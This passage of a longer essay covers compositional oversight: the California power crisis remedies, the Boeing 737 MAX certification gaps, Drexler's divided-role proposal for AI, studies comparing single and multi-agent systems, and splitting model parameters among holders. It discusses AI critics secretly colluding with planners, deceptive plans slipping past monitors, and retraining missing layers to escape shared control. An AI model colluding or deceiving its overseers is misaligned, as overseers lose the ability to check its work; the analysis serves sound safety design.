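Drought made scarcity much worse by leaving the Pacific Northwest with less hydroelectric power to sell. Average imports in late summer fell from 6,764 MW in 1999 to 3,627 MW in 2000, and California's own gas-fired plants had to supply about 10,000 MW on average, up from about 5,700. Borenstein and colleagues found that the relationship between demand on these plants and the size of the mark-up had hardly changed since 1998. The market had been vulnerable all along, but in 2000 it spent many more hours at the high levels of demand that led to large mark-ups.

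Fuel also cost more, partly because of how traders behaved in the gas market. FERC's staff calculated that Reliant's rapid buying and selling at one trading point had raised the gas price there by about $8.54 per million British thermal units in December 2000. Traders elsewhere reported false prices to the trade press. Since gas prices directly affected electricity prices, a regulator watching only the electricity market would have mistaken some of the increase for an ordinary rise in costs.

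The freeze on retail prices also harmed the utilities, which were supposed to pay off old investments with the difference between retail prices and lower wholesale prices. Once wholesale prices rose above retail prices, the utilities lost money on each sale, while most customers had no reason to use less. One utility went bankrupt and another threatened to. The freeze helps to explain why PG&E understated its bids, since it could not pass on the cost of bidding accurately.

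### Putting the calculation back together

The first remedies changed payments and trading obligations. On 8 December 2000, FERC made buyers who understated their needs bear the cost of the ISO's emergency purchases. A week later, it stopped requiring the utilities to sell their power to the Exchange, which ceased trading in January 2001. From June 2001, price limits and a duty to offer available power applied across the West. In 2003, the staff focused on information, recommending an explicit ban on false schedules, larger penalties, closer monitoring of trading platforms and access to the platforms' data. They also said that a single system for managing congestion across the West would make the congestion schemes impossible.

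California rebuilt its electricity market on 1 April 2009. The California ISO (2009) announced a day-ahead market that handled energy, transmission capacity and reserves together, using a model of the whole network under its control. The new market made day-ahead schedules financially binding and replaced three pricing zones with 3,000 pricing points, where prices reflected the cost of generating power and delivering it to each point. A trader who schedules power in a loop inside the modelled network therefore earns nothing, because the loop starts and ends at the same point and so at the same price.

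The redesign took more than eight years of study and negotiation. *Market Redesign and Technology Upgrade*, an early assessment, described the change as largely without incident. The crisis was already over by then, so the redesign did not end it. FERC's staff had considered it more important to let utilities sign long-term contracts.

Ownership stayed separate after the calculation was rejoined. The old utilities did not regain their monopoly over generation, and the ISO owned no power stations whose profits might influence its decisions. But the Exchange no longer had a separate job. The 1996 design had divided the work into steps, much like the conventional program that Parnas criticised, with one body selling energy and another then checking whether the lines could carry it. The two steps had never been nearly independent in Simon's sense, because the value of power in one place depends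 on whether a line can bring it there.

A regulator dividing an AI system could likewise let different companies own the parts while one body receives records of the traffic between them from every side. That would make the body a hub and concentrate risk there. California's ISO now runs the grid and the main short-term market, and its own department monitors that market. Before the market launched, the department's director gave FERC a sworn declaration that the department had the tools it needed. An error in the ISO's model can affect prices throughout the state. When the Exchange and the ISO produced separate prices, outsiders could at least compare them.

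The 2009 model also covered only the ISO's own grid, and Death Star's return route ran outside it. The ISO has since launched a wider day-ahead market that includes PacifiCorp, a large northwestern utility, according to E&E News' *California launches new Western electricity market*. An Enron email in 2000 named PacifiCorp as a participant in a similar congestion scheme. PacifiCorp's trades with California can now go through the ISO's market, but the market still doesn't cover the lines of utilities that haven't joined.

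## The Boeing 737 MAX: what approving parts says about the whole

California's grid operator checked its own records but missed a loop that closed in another party's records. Regulators still check systems part by part because checking the whole can take impossibly long. Suppose a system has ten modules, each with ten possible states. Checking the modules separately means examining 10 × 10 = 100 states. The joined system has 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, because any state of one module can occur with any combination of states in the others. At one check per second, checking the modules separately would take under two minutes, while checking the joined system would take about 317 years.

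The inspector can check modules in small groups instead of checking every combination of all ten. Ten modules form 45 pairs with 100 joint states each, so checking every pair takes 4,500 checks, or 75 minutes. Checking every group of three takes 120,000 checks, or about 33 hours. But these checks will miss a fault that appears only when four modules are in particular states. To stop at the 100 checks needed to test each module individually, the inspector needs some argument that combining the modules causes no new faults.

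### Promises between neighbours

Engineers call the usual argument assume-guarantee reasoning. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, describes it in *Composing Safe Systems* (2011). An engineer proves that module A meets condition p as long as its surroundings meet condition q, and that module B meets q as long as its surroundings meet p. When the engineer joins A and B, each becomes the other's surroundings, and both conditions hold. For example, a pump might keep the pressure below a limit as long as the relief valve opens within a second, while the valve opens within a second as long as the pressure stays below that limit.

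Each module's promise depends on the other's, so engineers usually avoid circular reasoning by ordering the promises in time. Both promises must hold at the start, and each must hold at the next moment if the other has held up to now.

The saving is real only if somebody has written down every assumption each module relies on and confirmed that a neighbouring module guarantees it. The modules must also affect each other only through the interfaces that the engineers analysed. Rushby points out that people who design modules for general use don't know which other modules theirs will work with, so it takes luck or unusual foresight for one module's guarantees to match another's assumptions.

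Assumptions can stay hidden even in a simple device. Safety-critical systems often use a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and the pair shuts down if their answers differ. Engineers know that this fails if both processors break and give the same wrong answer. Rushby used a program that searches for counterexamples, and added an assumption each time it found one, until he had four. In one of the new cases, both processors work correctly, but the component that feeds them sends each a different wrong input, and the two inputs happen to produce the same answer. A designer can prevent this by comparing the inputs as well. In another case, both processors receive the same wrong input, so they agree and no comparison inside the pair will reveal the error.

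### Keeping aircraft computers apart

Airliners once had separate computers for each function. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the navigation computers but could not stop them from calculating. Newer aircraft use integrated modular avionics, in which many functions share the same computers and network, so a fault in one program could in principle disable another.

Designers prevent this by partitioning. A small, heavily checked piece of software stops each program from writing into another's memory or monopolising the processor, and extra components on the network limit when each device may transmit. A configuration of many megabytes sets where each program runs and what it may exchange with the others, and the machine enforces it as an interface rule.

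Partitioning also makes it practical to approve modules one at a time. DO-297, the industry's 2005 guidance, describes accepting a computing module first, then a program that runs on it, then the assembled system, and finally its installation in an aircraft. Accepting a module does not by itself approve it for flight. Because the partitions protect existing programs from a new one, engineers can keep much of their earlier evidence when they add or replace something.

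Partitioning cannot make the permitted traffic correct. In Rushby's example, secret text can reach the public side of a system only through a program that removes the secrets. The partitions guarantee that nothing bypasses that program, but somebody still has to show that it removes the secrets. Safety is even harder to show, because it depends on many components acting together. Rushby writes that this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only aeroplanes and engines, not components.

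### Two secure computers that leak when joined

A system can lack a property that all its modules have, even if every message between them takes a permitted path. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed this for computers that hold secrets. The property was roughly that people without clearance cannot use what they are allowed to see to work out what cleared users have done.

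Lecture notes from the University of California, Davis, *Outline for May 19, 1997*, give a small example. Two computers, A and B, handle secret messages. At the end of a session, each publicly announces whether it has handled an odd or an even number of them. A cleared user sends messages to A, which also exchanges an unpredictable number of secret messages with its surroundings. An outsider who hears "odd" therefore learns nothing about the user. B works much the same way and is just as secure by itself.

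A and B can now be connected so that they exchange their unpredictable messages only with each other. If the user sends 3 messages to A, A sends 4 to B, and B sends 2 back, then A has handled 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, an odd number, and B has handled 4 + 2 = 6, an even number. Both totals include every message between A and B, so they differ only by the number of messages the user sent. The two announcements differ if that number is odd and match if it is even, so the user can choose which to send and pass a secret to the outside one bit at a time. An inspector who tested A or B alone would have found no fault, because A's other traffic hid the user's messages. Once the two are connected, B counts that traffic too, so it no longer hides them.

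Later work showed that the danger comes mainly from feedback, where each system's output affects the other. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that joining systems without feedback preserves his property. If B in the example sent its messages to a third computer instead of back to A, B's total would include an unknown number that A's did not, so comparing the announcements would reveal nothing.

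Designers can also require each module to have a stricter property. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described one, restrictiveness, that a combined system always has if all its modules have it. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, recommended another, separability, which is simpler but suits only systems where public activity never affects secret activity. A regulator who wants to approve modules separately faces the same choice between limiting how they connect and limiting what each may do.

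### One function across four parts

Flying an aircraft involves a lot of feedback, because the pilots and the machine respond to each other. In March 2017, the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX, an update of an airliner first certified in 1967. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

On both flights, software in the flight control computer called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had pushed the nose down when it should not have. MCAS used a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. If it did this by mistake, Boeing expected the pilots to correct it.

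The FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the documents Boeing submitted. Boeing had scattered its safety analyses across several documents and had reused parts of the previous 737's analyses without enough scrutiny.

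Meanwhile, MCAS had changed. Boeing's engineers did not regard the function as new, partly because the company had used a version on a military tanker. For the MAX, they analysed its failures under Revision C of the requirements, when it worked only at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing added settings for low speed in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, wrote that MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing saw no need for one because it had decided that high speed was the critical case.

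Boeing's case for MCAS relied on promises from each of its neighbours, and the review gives reasons to doubt all of them.

| Part | What Boeing's engineers relied on | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Analysing the worst combination of sensor failures would cover the rest | This missed hazards from one false reading |
| Computer | The analysis of the high-speed version still applied | The certified version also worked at low speed |
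| Stabiliser | Several mistaken movements were no worse than one | This held only if pilots corrected each movement before the next |
| Pilots | They would act at once to relieve heavy forces on the controls | The crews on the accident flights did not respond in this way |

The sensor had the weakness that Rushby found in the self-checking pair, since software that calculates correctly from a false reading gives a wrong command. MCAS did not compare readings from different sensors or limit its authority enough to contain the damage.

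Boeing had an aircraft-level analysis of combined failures. It covered one sensor failing completely while the other gave a false reading. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so the engineers did not update the analysis when they added MCAS. But a false reading from one sensor alone was more common, and MCAS made it far more dangerous.

The weakest assumption was that pilots would respond correctly to the moving stabiliser, although Boeing had taken it from the FAA's own guidance. A false sensor reading sets off other warnings in the cockpit, and Boeing had not properly considered whether these would distract the crew. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots had flown the previous 737, but the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX. Pilots were also in no position to guarantee the right response, because the description of MCAS was removed from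 the draft crew manual during certification. The FAA board that assessed training did not fully know about MCAS either.

### Who checked the parts

Under American rules, a manufacturer updating an approved aircraft must show that the changed areas, and the areas they affect, comply with the regulations, but it does not have to prove the rest again. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, and that it worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, the way systems work together or the people operating them. The procedure suits an aircraft that is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, meaning that its parts interact only weakly. MCAS strengthened the link between a sensor and the tail, so the unchanged parts needed to be reviewed again.

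At Boeing, the team that designed each system also assessed its safety. The reviewers could not identify an independent group that coordinated the assessments, or a document that set one method for all of them. They also reported a perception that Boeing used its hazard assessments to record designs it had already settled on rather than to improve them.

Boeing employees also did much of the approval work. The FAA authorised some of them to approve work on its behalf, under a system of delegation that many countries use. The FAA office that oversaw them had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little experience of airworthiness. An employee with a concern had to try to settle it within Boeing's delegated organisation before involving the FAA's experts, and had to submit a summary of any technical conversation with those experts. The reviewers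 found signs of undue pressure on these employees. They were in a similar position to the military officers who guarded high-yield weapons for the Atomic Energy Commission, except that they also had to judge complicated designs.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed both Boeing and the FAA after an 18-month investigation. The main factors it identified included production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, and conflicted representation, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

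### Disclosure or division?

These findings support a simpler explanation, that Boeing hid a dangerous change and the FAA had handed too much of its job to Boeing. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's investigators found Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, but the international reviewers also found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. They did not think extensive delegation was unsafe if the FAA stayed involved. The MAX was also never under separate control, because one company was responsible for the whole design and could have combined its analyses at any time.

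Disclosure would probably have helped a great deal, since an FAA engineer who knew that MCAS now worked at low speed, used one sensor and could act repeatedly might well have asked for a new assessment. But Boeing could disclose only the hazards it had recognised, and its engineers had stopped analysing MCAS before it took its final form. Even if Boeing had complied honestly with the rule on changed aircraft, nobody would have had a duty to study every interaction. In *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, Levin (2020) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the crashes "were not the result of a singular failure, technical mistake or mismanaged event".

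The MAX also complicates Rushby's point that regulators certify whole aircraft because parts can interact. The FAA certified the whole aircraft, but it relied on separate assessments of the parts, and nobody had combined the ones that concerned MCAS. A certificate for a whole system can therefore have the same gaps as certificates for its parts.

The repairs addressed both explanations. The FAA (2022) listed reliance on one sensor and repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its summary of the aircraft's return to service. Boeing had to produce an integrated safety assessment, dated August 2020, which an expert board accepted. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), simulator tests for certification had also exposed a possible failure of the flight control computer's processor and memory. The board evaluated new monitors to detect such failures.

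In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of airliners must now tell the FAA about the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, even where the FAA has delegated the approval work. The FAA must also approve the individual employees who do delegated work. The duty to disclose depends on what a system can do to the aircraft, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by describing the system as a minor part of an older one. In 2024, the FAA standardised its criteria for safety assessments across an airliner's systems, including flight controls.

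### Reading a certificate for a part

A certificate for a module can give a regulator good evidence that one version of it behaves as promised under stated conditions. To use that evidence when approving the combined system, the regulator needs a written record of the version, the promised behavior, the conditions, and the changes that would invalidate the certificate. On the MAX, a record of the version alone would have exposed a problem, because the safety analysis covered Revision C and the aircraft flew with Revision E.

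The certificate does not show whether the neighbouring modules meet those conditions. Someone with access to every module's records has to compare each assumption, including those about people, with the guarantee that is supposed to satisfy it. Even if they all match, connecting the modules can destroy some properties, as with McCullough's computers. For those properties, the regulator has to test the modules together, limit their connections or require a stricter property.

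In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) propose working towards a framework for AI agents like the graded certification used in aviation and car safety. They also warn that small errors can spread as agents exchange work. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so its developer has much more trouble promising how it will behave than a valve maker has promising that a relief valve will open within a second. Documents that one AI firm passes to another may therefore describe tests the model has passed without guaranteeing what the second firm needs to assume.

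## Drexler's proposal: AI as services and divided roles

Developers can't guarantee much about how a language model will behave, but they can decide what job to give it, what information it receives and who acts on its output. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued since 2019 that using very capable AI this way is better than building one powerful agent and trusting it.

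In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a book or designing a machine part. He called this alternative comprehensive AI services. Earlier writers had usually imagined a single agent pursuing its own goals. Developing a new service is also a bounded task, so AI services could help people build more services until the collection covered almost anything people wanted done, while each service still had a limited job.

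Drexler's argument for safety draws on two claims by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had argued that agents with very different goals would find the same steps useful, such as protecting themselves and gathering resources. Drexler replied that these steps help with goals about the long-term future, but a system translating a sentence has nothing left to achieve once it finishes, and gathering resources would only slow it down. Bostrom had also argued that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, from which Drexler concluded that even a superintelligent system can have a small goal.

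A narrow task can still require broad knowledge. Translating well, for example, takes some understanding of sport, chemistry and human motives. Drexler expected developers to divide expertise among modules wherever this made training efficient, without trying to restrict what any module could do. An inspector therefore could not assume that a chemistry module knew only chemistry, and would have to rely on limits on what the module receives, how long it runs and what its output can trigger.

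Drexler warned that AI services could help people build dangerous agents. He also called for more study of how to avoid emergent behaviour in which a group of services acts like a single agent.

### Five roles

By 2023, one large language model could do many of the jobs that Drexler had expected to need separate systems. He now proposed dividing roles, in what he called the open agency model. Drexler observed that a language model can produce many different answers to one request and that users discard most of them. He suggested treating plans the same way. In January 2025, he restated the roles in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*:

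- **Proposing:** several models compete to write plans for a goal that people have set.
- **Criticising:** other models compare the plans and look for faults.
- **Choosing:** people pick a plan, using the critics' advice.
- **Acting:** specialised agents carry out small steps, each with a budget and a schedule.
- **Auditing:** separate systems check the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

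Drexler thinks dividing roles suits large projects that need many skills over a long time. He accepts that a single agent may work well for a narrow task that requires fast decisions, such as driving a car.

He also warns that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A very capable model could fill any or all of the roles. The open agency model therefore does not make the parts small enough to inspect. The critic may be as large and opaque as the planner, and an overseer mostly learns about both from the documents that pass between them.

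### Building a factory

Drexler gives building a factory as an example of a suitable task. Suppose, to invent some details, that a company wants a battery factory built within two years for $200 million.

| Handover | What the overseer can read | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Managers to planning models | The goal, budget, deadline and legal limits | Anything the managers forgot to ask for |
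| Planning models to critics | Every plan, including those the managers later reject | Why a model proposed a particular design |
| Critics to managers | Objections, and where the critics disagree | Faults that every critic missed |
| Managers to agents | The approved plan, with spending limits and permissions | How separately approved tasks will interact |
| Agents to auditors | Orders, invoices and test results | Actions that left no record |
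| Auditors to managers | Differences between the plan and the work | Faults in the plan itself |

One planning model's plan would save $3 million by installing one cooling pump instead of two. A critic objects that the factory would overheat if the pump failed. The managers accept the rest of the plan but require two pumps, and they authorize a purchasing agent to spend up to $6 million on them. An auditor later compares the order with the delivery note, finds only one pump, and alerts the managers before work continues.

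A person could have read a document and stopped the project at every handover. But that person could not have told from the documents whether the planning model was trying to save money or cause a fire, because the proposal would read the same either way. Drexler answers that managers can reject any plan a model explains badly, and that several independent checks make it less important to know what each model intended.

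The arrangement also needs a critic that reviews the whole plan. If one critic studies the pumps and another studies the wiring, neither may notice that both pumps depend on the same fuse. Boeing's separate safety analyses for the 737 MAX had a similar gap.

### Aguirre's rule for combinations

The physicist Aguirre (2025) proposed laws along similar lines in the essay *Keep The Future Human*. He wants the strictest rules for AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent. A small language model is general but has little autonomy or intelligence, while the Go-playing program AlphaGo is highly intelligent but narrow.

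Aguirre considers systems with only one of these properties the least worrying. Systems with two are more useful but need much more careful management. He would not let anyone build a system with all three until its developers could guarantee it was secure. The measures he proposes include legal limits on computing power and, according to Keep The Future Human, strict legal responsibility for the developers of systems that combine all three.

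The *Engineering the future* chapter of *Keep The Future Human* cites Drexler and allows for systems assembled from parts. Some parts might be opaque, but none would come close to having all three properties. The assembled system could be general and highly capable as long as people kept control of it. Aguirre admits that this may take more engineering than training one huge model. He argues that limits on computing power would help by making the huge model less practical.

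This division of roles depends heavily on the people who choose between plans. In the factory example, the system that proposes, criticises and builds is already general and capable. If the managers let a model choose the plan, the system gains autonomy even though nobody has changed its other parts. A regulator who classified each model separately would not notice the change. Checking that a manager signs each plan would not help either, because a manager could satisfy that rule by approving everything within seconds.

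Aguirre would also require guarantees for whatever the AI does without people. Each guarantee would give a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs. Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for larger ones, but calls this very ambitious.

### Whether tasks divide

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the 2019 report with Drexler, doubted that important tasks would divide so neatly. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he used his own essay as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay.

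Ngo objected to requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module does and what passes between modules, though he did not object to modules themselves. Developers usually get better results when they train a whole system together and let it learn its own internal representations. A developer who insists on readable interfaces may therefore lose to one who does not. Aguirre acknowledges that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in forms people cannot read, but thinks human understanding should come first.

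Ngo also asked what would combine the services. A system that can direct many services towards any new task needs a broad understanding of the world and must follow long-term plans. If this integrator has a goal of its own, it can use every other service to pursue that goal. Ngo expected Drexler to answer that the integrator could itself consist of bounded services, which would again raise the question of whether such a division could compete.

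In 2022, Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that either the separate services lack whatever makes intelligence powerful, so they cannot do the important work, or one of them has enough general intelligence to pose the whole safety problem by itself. He was responding to an imagined version of Drexler and warned that he might have misrepresented Drexler's actual views.

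In his later essays, Drexler accepts that the parts may be extremely capable. He argues that a capable part need not pose the full danger of a unified system, because a planner cannot act on its plan and an agent receives only a limited task. This argument is reasonable if those limits hold. It is much weaker if a planner can persuade the people who choose among plans, or write a plan whose harmful effect only another very capable system could recognise, because safety then depends on the critics that review the plans.

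Soares also objected that somebody else may build an undivided system, and that it may become dangerous before the divided ones can do anything about it. Division cannot solve this problem. Drexler agrees that safety requires preventing such systems from achieving dangerous goals, and that the necessary coordination may be difficult. Ngo was more pessimistic and thought nobody should rely on global coordination to stop people from building them. Aguirre's limits on computing power are an attempt at that coordination.

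### The pressure to remove people

Even a well-divided system may later be combined. Ngo expected companies to reduce the human role to save time. If a chief executive cannot improve on an AI system's advice, or on another system's way of carrying it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. Without the executive, the services become one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

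Similarly, the military pushed for custody of complete nuclear weapons because each handover took time. In his 2019 report, Drexler tries to reduce such delays by distinguishing three roles for people: participating in the work, guiding it by setting objectives, and monitoring it so they can intervene when something goes wrong. Guiding and monitoring need not slow the work. Participating may, but it is optional, and Drexler thinks it can also contribute to the work. A manager who approves each purchase for the factory is participating, while one who sets the budget and receives warnings is guiding and monitoring.

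Drexler made this argument about basic AI research, which does not have to affect the outside world directly, and said that automating applications raises different problems. In the factory, a warning may arrive after an agent has signed a contract or poured concrete, so someone has to decide which steps must wait for approval.

### Could the parts work together against people?

Critics and auditors are of little use if they secretly cooperate with the systems they check. Drexler thinks designers can make such collusion unlikely, even among systems that nobody trusts. His 2025 list, which adds limits on communication to the conditions he gave in 2019, contrasts these circumstances:

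| Feature | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one refusal | The others can continue | The plot fails |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Any two systems can talk | Information follows a few set channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions others can observe | Made once, mostly out of sight |
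| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Limited and uneven |

He argues that good engineering favours the right-hand column anyway. Designers want several competing proposals, critics that look for different faults, and few unnecessary connections. A model with fixed parameters and no memory of earlier cases also gives more stable results. He thinks even a selfish superintelligent system would conclude that deception was too risky, because one of its many critics might expose it.

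The strength of this reply depends on how different the critics are. Suppose each of five critics misses 40% of deceptive plans. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same plan only about 1% of the time (0.4<sup>5</sup>). If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, all five miss 40% of deceptive plans. If half of each critic's misses come from a shared blind spot, covering 20% of deceptive plans, adding more critics with that blind spot cannot bring the failure rate below 20%.

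Giving every critic a veto also blocks some good plans. If each of five independent critics rejects 5% of good plans, together they will block about 23% of them. A company that tires of these delays may switch to a majority vote, but then three colluding critics are enough to approve a bad plan.

Drexler also assumes that designers can control what information reaches each system during training and use. This is harder over a two-year building project than for a single question. Auditors need a record of past decisions, but a shared record also lets systems observe one another and respond later, so the designer would have to decide which parts each critic may read. Drexler developed his argument for systems that answer questions and extended it to plans by treating a plan as a kind of answer. He has not tested it on a long project.

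### What dividing the work costs

Researchers have begun to measure whether dividing an AI system improves or worsens its performance. Many earlier comparisons were unfair because the divided system used more computation. Tran and Kiela gave both kinds of system the same number of thinking tokens, the fragments of text a model produces while working on an answer. Their paper, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), reports that single agents consistently matched or beat divided systems on questions whose answers require several linked facts.

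*PACE* (2026) breaks down their results for debate, in which several agents argue about an answer:

| Thinking tokens | Debate's average score minus the single agent's |
|---|---|
| 100 | +0.077 |
| 500 | −0.012 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | −0.023 to −0.035 |

The advantage at 100 tokens means little, because both systems ran out of tokens before they had finished reasoning.

Tran and Kiela explain the pattern with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let A be the correct answer, C everything the first agent has read and M the message it passes on. Then

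I(A; M) ≤ I(A; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Writing a message can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. A single agent that keeps all of C therefore has an advantage, provided that it uses everything it has read. Models often use long texts badly, and in that case the theory allows a divided system to catch up.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, modeled this trade-off and applied the model to reconciling ledgers. Dividing a task helps when giving each agent less to read prevents more errors than the handovers add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent gets a long ledger right 80% of the time. If two agents split the ledger, each gets its half right 92% of the time, and the handover preserves everything necessary 97% of the time. If these chances are independent, the pair succeeds 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.97 ≈ 82% of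 the time and beats the single agent. If the handover works only 94% of the time, the pair's success rate falls just below 80%.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) tested roles closer to Drexler's, comparing a single agent with a three-role team that included a planner and an executor. With the same total number of calls to the model, tuning improved the single agent's success rate by 9.7 percentage points and the team's by 11.2. The 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). When the team could use two to three times as much computation, it succeeded on 73.9% of tasks, the same as the single agent.

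Whether dividing the work helps also depends on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested AI systems that write programs and prove them correct. Dividing the work into subgoals gave clearly better results with Gemini-3, but worse results with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. The researchers found the divided system's progress easy to follow because they could see which subgoals it had completed. Drexler wants this benefit, but a readable list of subgoals does not show that an overseer would catch deception.

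These results give some support to Ngo, since dividing the work rarely improved a capable agent's performance when computation was equal. But the losses were small, and the three-role team had no measurable loss. A regulator could reasonably ask companies to accept losses that small for work that is easier to check. The evidence is weakest for the long projects Drexler has in mind. *PACE* also discusses experiments by Kim and colleagues on editing code and using a computer terminal, where coordination and the spread of errors limited the gains from adding agents to an already capable one. *WybeCoder* offers only anecdotal evidence that division helped over hundreds of model calls.

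None of these comparisons imposed Drexler's safeguards against collusion. Withholding information from a critic and limiting whom it can contact would make it harder for AI systems to cooperate against people, but the critic would also receive less of what it needs when work is handed over. The safest way to divide a system may therefore perform worse than the ones researchers have tested.

### Many components, one owner

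In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of essays, Drexler writes that AI systems with many components "have become dominant". He quotes a February 2024 statement from Berkeley's AI researchers that such systems increasingly produce the best results. This is evidence about how developers build AI products, but it does not show that different parties control the components, and Drexler's model does not require them to.

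One company can run the planner, critics, agents and auditors on its own computers, using copies of the same model. It can read every message, rewrite a critic's instructions or remove an auditor. Although the work is divided, the company still controls every part, like a Taiwanese clinic that employed its own pharmacist. Drexler's arrangement might protect the company from a faulty or deceptive model, but it would not stop the company from using the system to harm others.

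To create separate control, a law would have to assign at least one necessary role to an outside party. For example, an outside auditor might control whether agents can spend money and have a right to see the rejected plans as well as the chosen one. Using a different company's critic could also make the critics more diverse, as Drexler's reply on collusion requires. But if both companies rent the same underlying model, their critics may miss the same problems.

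## Dividing one model's parameters among several holders

One company can hold all of Drexler's roles because it has a complete copy of every model it uses. Dividing a model's parameters among several holders would separate control more strictly, because no holder would have a working model. All the holders would have to cooperate each time anyone ran the model or trained it further. Researchers call this shared model governance.

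*Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving each party some of a model's parameters in ordinary readable form. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, worried that a model trained over months or years becomes valuable enough to steal. Existing cryptographic methods let several parties compute on secrets together, but were far too slow for training a large model. Splitting the parameters was a simpler approach, and the researchers asked how hard it would be for one party to replace the parameters it lacked.

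### Alice's layer and Bob's layers

The models in question are neural networks, which consist of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them with its parameters and sends a new list, called activations, to the next layer. In the paper's example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds all the others. They carry out each training step together:

1. Alice runs some training examples through her layer.
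2. She sends the activations to Bob.
3. Bob runs them through his layers, compares the result with the correct answers, and adjusts his parameters to reduce the error.
4. He sends Alice gradients, which are numbers showing how a change in each activation would affect the error.
5. Alice uses the gradients to adjust her own layer.

To run the finished model, Alice sends activations to Bob, who completes the calculation. Neither ever sends parameters, and either can stop the model by refusing to answer. But each collects a long record of how the other's part behaves.

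### What it costs to replace a missing part

Bob could try to do without Alice by filling her layer with random numbers and retraining the model until it works again. Martic and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, who has all the training data and everything else except the missing parameters. They measured security as

H(α) = min E[C′(α) / C(α)],

where C(α) is the number of steps the original training took to reach a given level of performance, C′(α) is the number of steps retraining takes to reach the same level, and E is the average over repeated attempts. The minimum is over all the retraining methods available to the attacker. At α = 1 the model performs as well as the original ever did, and at α = 0.8 it has made 80% of the original's improvement over an untrained model. H cannot exceed 1, because an attacker can always train a new model from scratch.

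The researchers erased one layer or small block of layers at a time and retrained the model. They used two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They also used three agents that learn by trial and error. A3C and Rainbow play Atari games, and IMPALA performs tasks in simulated environments.

Both image networks needed about 40% of their original training to recover fully, which the researchers report as typical in many of their settings. Partial recovery was often much quicker, especially for ResNet50. ResNet50 has connections that skip layers, which may spread what it has learned more widely.

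A holder could not gain much security by keeping more parameters. Some layers had hundreds of times as many parameters as others, but this made little difference to how hard they were to replace. A layer's type and position mattered more. In A3C, for example, early layers were often harder to replace than later ones.

The game-playing agents were harder to restore than the image networks. An agent with a missing layer probably plays badly, so it has to rediscover the situations it can learn from. One of them, Rainbow, recovered much more easily when the researchers gave it records of games played by the complete agent. Keeping a model divided therefore requires protecting records of its use as well as its parameters.

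### A $100 million model

Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and Bob lacks one of its layers. If H(1) is 0.4, he can recover the model's full performance for $40 million.

A slightly worse model could be far cheaper. Suppose reaching 80% of the improvement originally cost $10 million, and H(0.8) is 0.2. Bob can reach the same level for 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million. The 0.2 multiplies the $10 million, not the full $100 million, because H(0.8) compares the cost of partial recovery only with the original cost of reaching that level.

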